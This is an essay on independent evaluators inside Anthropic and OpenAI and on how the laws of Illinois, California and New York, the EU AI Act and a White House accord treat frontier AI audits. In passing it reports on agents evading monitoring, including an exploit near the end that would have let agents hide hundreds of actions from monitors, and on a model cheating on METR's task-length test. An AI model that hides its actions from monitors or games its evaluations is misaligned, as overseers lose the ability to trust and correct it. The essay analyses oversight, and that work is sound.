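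The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, that had even stricter terms. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building.

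OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently reveal that it had done so. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether an important qualification had been removed from a finding.

The private report had an effect. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, although they had not verified the repairs. Like Hawaii's child support agency, OpenAI could fix these faults without giving up a product or missing a deadline.

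### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. An evaluator could read that material and publish a reasoned conclusion instead.

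Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The story gives no end date for the arrangement.

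Anthropic normally withholds architectural details from evaluators because it fears leaks to competitors they may also work for, but it generally tries to share those details after an internal check when the question is important enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. If METR suspected that a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, it would have to persuade Anthropic that the suspicion justified a look at the design, possibly before it had much evidence.

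Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, since readers will at least know when METR objects to a redaction.

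These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Some of the disagreement is hard to avoid, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a new training method made a model more capable but also more deceptive, the company would want to keep the method secret, while an evaluator would need to describe it.

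The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee may be less frank with a manager in the room, but the Reuters story doesn't mention whether Anthropic agreed to them.

Anthropic offers most other evaluators less. It is developing three tiers:

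- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- In the third, they get employee-like access and publication rights similar to the second tier's. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, starts in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Afterwards, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic in this review, even if neither side intends that. Anthropic could reduce the problem by setting out in advance what an evaluator must do to move up a tier.

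### The first published results

On 5 November METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. The study was separate from the embedded team's work and started well before it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even so, it is the best example so far of what an evaluator with deep access can find and publish.

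The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the estimate is very uncertain. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

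Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model, because METR had access to models that Anthropic had not yet released and included them. METR also looked at informal polls of Anthropic's employees, who estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. It gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider who had only the polls might have published a much higher number.

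METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

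McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic would have a commercial reason to make it even if the danger were small. METR's table helps readers see where they have to take its word, but they can't use it to judge how well METR interpreted the redacted evidence. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

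Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. She wants outsiders to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that scientists can form their own views and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies. She thinks METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close to this standard, although it left out the team's prompts and code. The November study fell much further short of it.

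A second evaluator with the same access could partly make up for the missing evidence by repeating the analysis without seeing METR's conclusions, much as engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. Both evaluators would still rely on records that Anthropic supplied.

The speed-up finding is also a weak test of whether Anthropic would tolerate bad news, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might have welcomed evidence of faster progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, was less comfortable for the company. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

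Anthropic let METR publish that disagreement. McCandlish said the company would soon release its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stood against its safety policy, along with new safety measures.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different job.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. This kind of training rewards a model for good results. METR can sample checkpoints and read records of the model's behaviour and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

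Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether a model behaves as intended after the later stages of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the work, which makes Goodfire more like a reviewer inside the integrator's organisation.

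Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

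Apollo will be able to see relevant code, training data and records of rewards, and to query intermediate checkpoints. But its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

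Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

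Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored an alarm during a training run. If Apollo finds the alarm in the monitoring records, it can publish that the alarm occurred, subject to any redactions. If the managers' response left no record, Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not report what the engineer said.

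The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour. It also protects OpenAI most when the only evidence is what people remember. California's technology department took no minutes of its meetings with agencies' leaders, and under a rule like this an outsider could have published very little about those meetings.

| | Pilot at OpenAI | METR's speed study at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo's team at OpenAI |
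|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | About 2.5 full-time | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | Eleven weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| What they can see | Code and documents on monitoring, some technical staff | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legal advice and usually architecture | Agreed models, code and training records, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
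| What they can publish | A broad summary | Conclusions, without most of the key evidence | Findings without approval, subject to redactions in set categories | Two reports, subject to redactions and the rule on attestations |
| Can they reveal redactions? | No | Yes | Yes, and criticise them | Yes, and explain their effect |

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements do not fulfil this pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under a voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

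OpenAI says its evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. It calls the agreements a first phase, with longer embedded projects to follow, so it may still keep the promise.

The terms published so far support Mowshowitz's view. Anthropic's terms list what METR may not see, while OpenAI's list what each evaluator may see. The difference matters when an evaluator finds something unexpected. If Apollo finds signs that a problem began in a model outside its agreement, it has to ask OpenAI for more access, whereas METR's team at Anthropic could probably open the files without asking.

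A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October made these limits more sensitive. A company spokesperson said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

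The two accounts may describe the same events, since telling an evaluator something important could break a rule on confidential information. Without the details, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Employees on an authorised list know they may speak, but the list gives everyone else more reason to keep quiet.

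### Who pays, and are six people enough?

METR accepts no funding from Anthropic or other AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations, and on public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. However, Anthropic gave METR free access to its models for the speed study, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

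METR is more financially independent than most state IV&V contractors. But it still depends on the companies for access, and the companies choose their evaluators, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. A company that disliked METR's reports could not cut METR's budget, though it could invite a different evaluator next time.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is hard to reconcile with that. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and that Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic and Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five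 years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Georgia applies a similar rule to firms that review its technology projects.

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might make another offer.

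Donations avoid these conflicts but may not pay for enough people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, a comparison Anthropic had also used. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

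METR's speed study took about two and a half people 11 weeks and answered one main question, with a wide range of uncertainty. This roughly suggests that a team of six could carry out about two such studies at a time, or perhaps nine or ten a year if it did nothing else. Such a team could examine a few important risks well, but it could not follow every training run, incident and change to the safeguards.

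The six can't easily borrow help either, because METR protects Anthropic's secrets by keeping their work separate even from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. Apollo's team avoids some of the problem by limiting itself to four claims, but it misses anything outside them. Krell suggests that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

### No announced right to delay a model

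Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms mentions no right for METR to delay a training run or a release. OpenAI says METR can choose what to investigate within a run, but doesn't mention any say over whether the run continues. The terms Apollo announced also concern what it can see and publish. Under these terms, the evaluators have a reporting role.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the incidents of 2026, but the companies made those decisions themselves.

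Publication can also be too slow to influence a decision. METR's speed study came out a week after the work ended, while the summary of the pilot at OpenAI took more than ten weeks. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious fault can tell the company the same day, but the public may not hear about it until the company has trained and released the model.

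## What must happen after an adverse audit of a frontier AI developer?

The published terms for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't oblige either company to act on a finding, but a law could require them to. Illinois, California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier developers, and in September 2026 six American companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

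Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The framework promises that staff won't use a new model widely inside the company until someone has tested whether it can evade monitoring. An auditor later finds that engineers widely used a model for six weeks before anyone ran the test, which the model then passed. The developer has broken its own rule, but as far as anyone knows it has done no harm.

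### A yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

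The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, so the law calls for promises like the one in the example.

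The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. This check is narrower than the "safety audits of frontier AI models" described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could follow a weak framework and get a clean report even though its model is dangerous. Stricter rules give a developer more ways to fail. If the framework in the example had promised only to test the model "in good time", the auditor might have found no breach.

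Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as one. The fee can't depend on the result. Unlike Gujarat's rules, the law doesn't limit how many years in a row a firm may audit the same developer, or provide for disqualifying a dishonest auditor. It doesn't provide for backchecks either.

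The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The access clause doesn't mention interviews with staff. The auditor could discover the six weeks by comparing usage records with the date of the test, but would find it harder to learn whether a manager had skipped the test on purpose.

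### How the finding reaches the state

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. If a company ran 39 of 40 promised tests on time and one late, an auditor could decide that it had substantially complied and still list the late test. Or the auditor could leave it out, reasoning that a late test isn't material if the model passes.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the law. Unlike the reviewer at Midland, the auditor has no duty to report directly to officials, so the developer that broke the rule would be the one to tell officials about the six weeks.

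The developer also makes the redactions, and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Officials can request the report, but the Act grants them access only "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes.

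Unlike METR at Anthropic, the Illinois auditor has no stated right to object publicly to a redaction, and the developer may impose confidentiality requirements that prevent the auditor from doing so.

The finding may also be old by the time anyone outside the company reads it. Suppose the engineers started using the model in February 2028 and the auditor delivered the report that December. The developer could publish the report in January 2029, 11 months after the breach began, when a newer model might have replaced the one they were using.

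Developers must report actual incidents to officials much faster. The developer would have 72 hours to report it if the model, outside a test, had deceived the developer to get around its monitoring in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary might reveal the late test before the auditor did, but these summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests.

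### A fine in Illinois, but no order to stop

In Illinois a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so the attorney general could sue over the six weeks. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act, and the attorney general doesn't have to sue or reply to the report.

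A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. It would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations either. It could avoid a second violation by running the test on time or by weakening its promise. The Illinois General Assembly allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could announce that engineers may use a model for two months before the test, and the next auditor would judge the developer by that rule. California's FI$Cal project similarly looked better whenever officials approved a later completion date.

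An adverse report makes it riskier for the developer to claim that it follows its framework. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who had read about the six weeks would struggle to use that exception.

The Act doesn't give the auditor, the agency or the attorney general the power to halt training, internal use or release. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general could look for grounds for a court order in those laws.

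The Act has a filing requirement that resembles a licence, but the agency has no stated power to reject a filing because of a bad audit. From January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

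### California sets rules for auditors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and comply with them. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. SB 53 doesn't require an audit. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive described as a framework for independent evaluation and audits, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

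California's SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for recognising them. It must also work out how to suspend or end that recognition, for example after a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says the new rules don't require a developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit before it develops or releases a model. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary.

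SB 813 requires these organisations to report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on matters such as their methods, governance and funding. It doesn't require them to disclose what they found at any particular company.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register with the agency. An audit of the framework in the example would probably count, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow that framework. It is less clear whether METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports would count, since METR mainly judges how dangerous the models are.

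*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company. The report must include the results, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting evidence for at least ten years. But the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report, send it to the state, or carry out the remedies.

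A developer in California could therefore learn about the six weeks from its auditor and tell nobody. The attorney general could still sue under SB 53, but someone would first have to reveal the breach. A developer that expected a bad result could also decide not to commission an audit.

The sanctions in AB 1405 fall on the auditor. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign someone who held a significant role in the matter under review at the company within the past 12 months. (Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules are exempt from some of these requirements.)

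These rules address several conflicts of interest that Illinois leaves open. For now, though, developers can avoid the audits that California regulates in detail. Illinois makes audits compulsory but has few rules for auditors.

### The stronger bills California did not adopt

SB 813 gives a voluntary audit one modest legal effect. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider that the developer had an audit that met a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

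An early draft went much further, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn the certificate from any that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Losing the certificate would therefore have made the developer easier to sue, even if no official acted. But the draft had the same weakness as Gujarat's old system, because developers would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

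The version under discussion in July 2026 had already dropped certification. It still covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis of *SB 813* by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted definition of an audit covers only controls needed to comply with state law.

In 2024 the California Legislature passed *SB 1047*, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required an annual outside audit from 2026. It would also have banned developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for most purposes beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The auditor would have checked compliance with that ban, so an adverse finding could have meant that the release was illegal, not merely that the developer had broken a promise.

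New York's RAISE Act doesn't require an audit either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by the Illinois law, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, and DLA Piper (2026) finds the three very similar apart from the Illinois audits. Cooley (2026) sees those audits as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. In New York, an auditor would discover the six weeks only if the developer had chosen to hire one.

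### The European Commission can take a model off the market

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority much more power to respond to adverse findings, though it doesn't require a yearly audit of frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, mainly through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the Illinois threshold.

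An outside evaluator's findings can reach the AI Office through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act that the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to write and follow a safety framework. They also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is as safe as one that has already gone through the Code's process or they can't find suitable evaluators after an early search.

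The developer includes any available reports from these evaluators in its report on the model to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality. The regulator therefore receives more than the public, which may see only a summary.

But these evaluators examine the model and don't have to check whether staff followed the framework. They would test whether the model could evade monitoring and find, as the developer eventually did, that it passed, but they might never learn about the six weeks.

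If the AI Office heard about the breach some other way, it could demand documents under Article 91 of the Act. If those weren't enough to judge whether the developer had complied, Article 92 would let it evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a specific risk, but the alert doesn't oblige the Commission to open an evaluation.

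Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer:

- take measures to comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request, refuses access for an evaluation or breaks the relevant rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

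The Commission would be unlikely to withdraw a model over one late test if the model passed. It would more plausibly negotiate a promise from the developer. If a developer under investigation for a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. The developer might agree, for instance, to keep each new model away from most engineers until a named manager had signed the test results. The developer could then no longer weaken that rule just by publishing a new framework.

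The Commission has discretion at each stage and no deadline for using these powers, much like California's technology department. Unlike the reactor at Diablo Canyon, a model can stay in use while officials investigate, because its developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release it.

The Commission would also find it harder to control what a company does with a model before release. Withdrawal and recall apply to models that a company has put on the market, but the engineers in the example used theirs internally. The Commission could perhaps restrict internal use or training to reduce systemic risk, though Article 93 mentions neither. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules for only a few months, so it is not yet clear how strictly it will read them.

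### The White House accord relies on company boards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a one-page document in which the companies commit to four layers of controls and audits.

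The first two layers are internal. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and a separate team makes sure the monitoring works. In the third layer, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the auditor's reports. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) makes the committee responsible for ensuring that "any issues identified are remediated".

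The auditor in the example would report the six weeks to this committee, which would then have to make sure the company fixed the problem. That is more than Illinois requires of anyone. But the accord sets no deadline for the repair and no penalty for failing to make it. Its four layers also don't include publication, so the public might never find out whether the committee acted.

The committee could still be useful, because directors who hear directly from the auditor are harder to mislead than Cover Oregon's board was. A company's board can also delay a model without waiting for a regulator or a court. However, a delay would cost the company money, and the directors are responsible for the company's success as well as its safety.

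The companies can also largely choose what to audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. A company could hire a friendly firm to answer a narrow question and still claim to have kept its promise.

The accord raises the possibility of later making these steps law. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (around the start of February 2027).

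A federal law could replace some of the state rules. Illinois will let developers comply with its Act by following a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if the federal requirements include audits at least roughly as strict as the Act's and comparable incident reporting. The accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary and its four layers contain no duty to report incidents to the government.

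From 2028, the accord and the Illinois law could reinforce each other at companies covered by both. The Illinois law would require the developer to publish the finding about the six weeks, and the accord would give the public a named group of directors to ask about the repair. But of the outside bodies in these arrangements, only the European Commission would have an express power to take the model off the market.

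| Regime | Reporting role | Trigger role | Deciding role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The auditor reports to the developer | Limited: the report obliges the developer to publish a redacted copy, but not to fix anything | No power to halt a model; the attorney general may seek a fine |
| California | An auditor reports to the developer, if the developer hires one | None | No power to halt a model; the attorney general may seek a fine under SB 53 |
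| New York | No required auditor | None | No power that depends on an audit |
| European Union | External evaluators' reports go to the AI Office through developers that signed the Code; appointed experts evaluate for the Commission | None: an expert's finding or a panel's alert may prompt action but doesn't require it | The Commission may require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may fine it for refusing |
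| White House accord | The auditor reports to a committee of the board | A voluntary promise that the committee will ensure repairs | The company's own board |

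## What would give an external AI audit the power to stop something?

No law or agreement on frontier developers so far requires anyone to stop a model because an outside audit went badly. Earlier projects, including some that stopped and some that continued despite warnings, suggest seven conditions that could give an audit more force. The evidence comes from a few cases in other fields, so the last column of the table is a judgement.

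| Condition | Earlier evidence | Does it look necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that cannot go ahead without the audit | Diablo Canyon could not load fuel during its review; Rhode Island could launch against federal advice | Yes |
| A standard precise enough to fail | California had no written criteria for suspending a project, so officials could always wait for the next report | Yes |
| Access before the risky step | METR reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after its release | Yes, to stop that step |
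| An auditor the developer cannot choose, pay or dismiss alone | Gujarat's auditors became far more honest once others chose, paid and checked them | Probably, though at Diablo Canyon the regulator's approval of the utility's choice seems to have been enough |
| An official who must act by a deadline | California took 29 months to end most of its motor vehicle project | Only if work continues while the official decides |
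| A sanction larger than the gain from going ahead | Rhode Island's threatened penalty was under 0.2% of the system's cost | Yes, if the developer could ignore an order |
| A quick appeal | Chevron's dispute over one notice lasted almost five years | Helpful |

### Finding a step that can wait

An audit requirement for AI needs to be tied to a visible step, as the Diablo Canyon review was tied to the loading of fuel. That step could be a public release or the start of pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage of building a model, so a company is unlikely to begin it casually. Internal use is harder to control because engineers can start using a model a few at a time.

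*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a federal law that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. A much more capable new model could not help develop later models until a waiting period had passed, so starting this kind of internal use would become a clear step. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own.

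Fourteen days is shorter than any of the recent studies inside these companies. The pilot at OpenAI took three weeks, METR's speed study at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Apollo plans to spend four months at OpenAI. Ninety days would be long enough for the speed study but not for Apollo's work. Evaluators who already work inside a company could begin before training ends, but they would still have to repeat some tests on the finished model.

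### A standard that a model can fail

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, shows how hard it is to write a clear limit. One threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a doubling means two years' normal progress in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

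In August Anthropic reported a speed-up factor of less than two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic would therefore have had to halt under a rule triggered by a plausible crossing, but probably not under one that required a crossing to be more likely than not.

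OpenAI has proposed basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from models that reason step by step, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. METR had a similar problem when it tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR (2026) acknowledges that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating.

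Narrower standards are easier to fail. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding holes in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such holes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October. An outsider could have judged that comparison, but Anthropic set the target, ran the test and declared success itself.

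OpenAI wants the criteria for passing its first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). An auditor could apply a test such as "no known method lets an agent hide its actions from the monitors". OpenAI would have failed that test in the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

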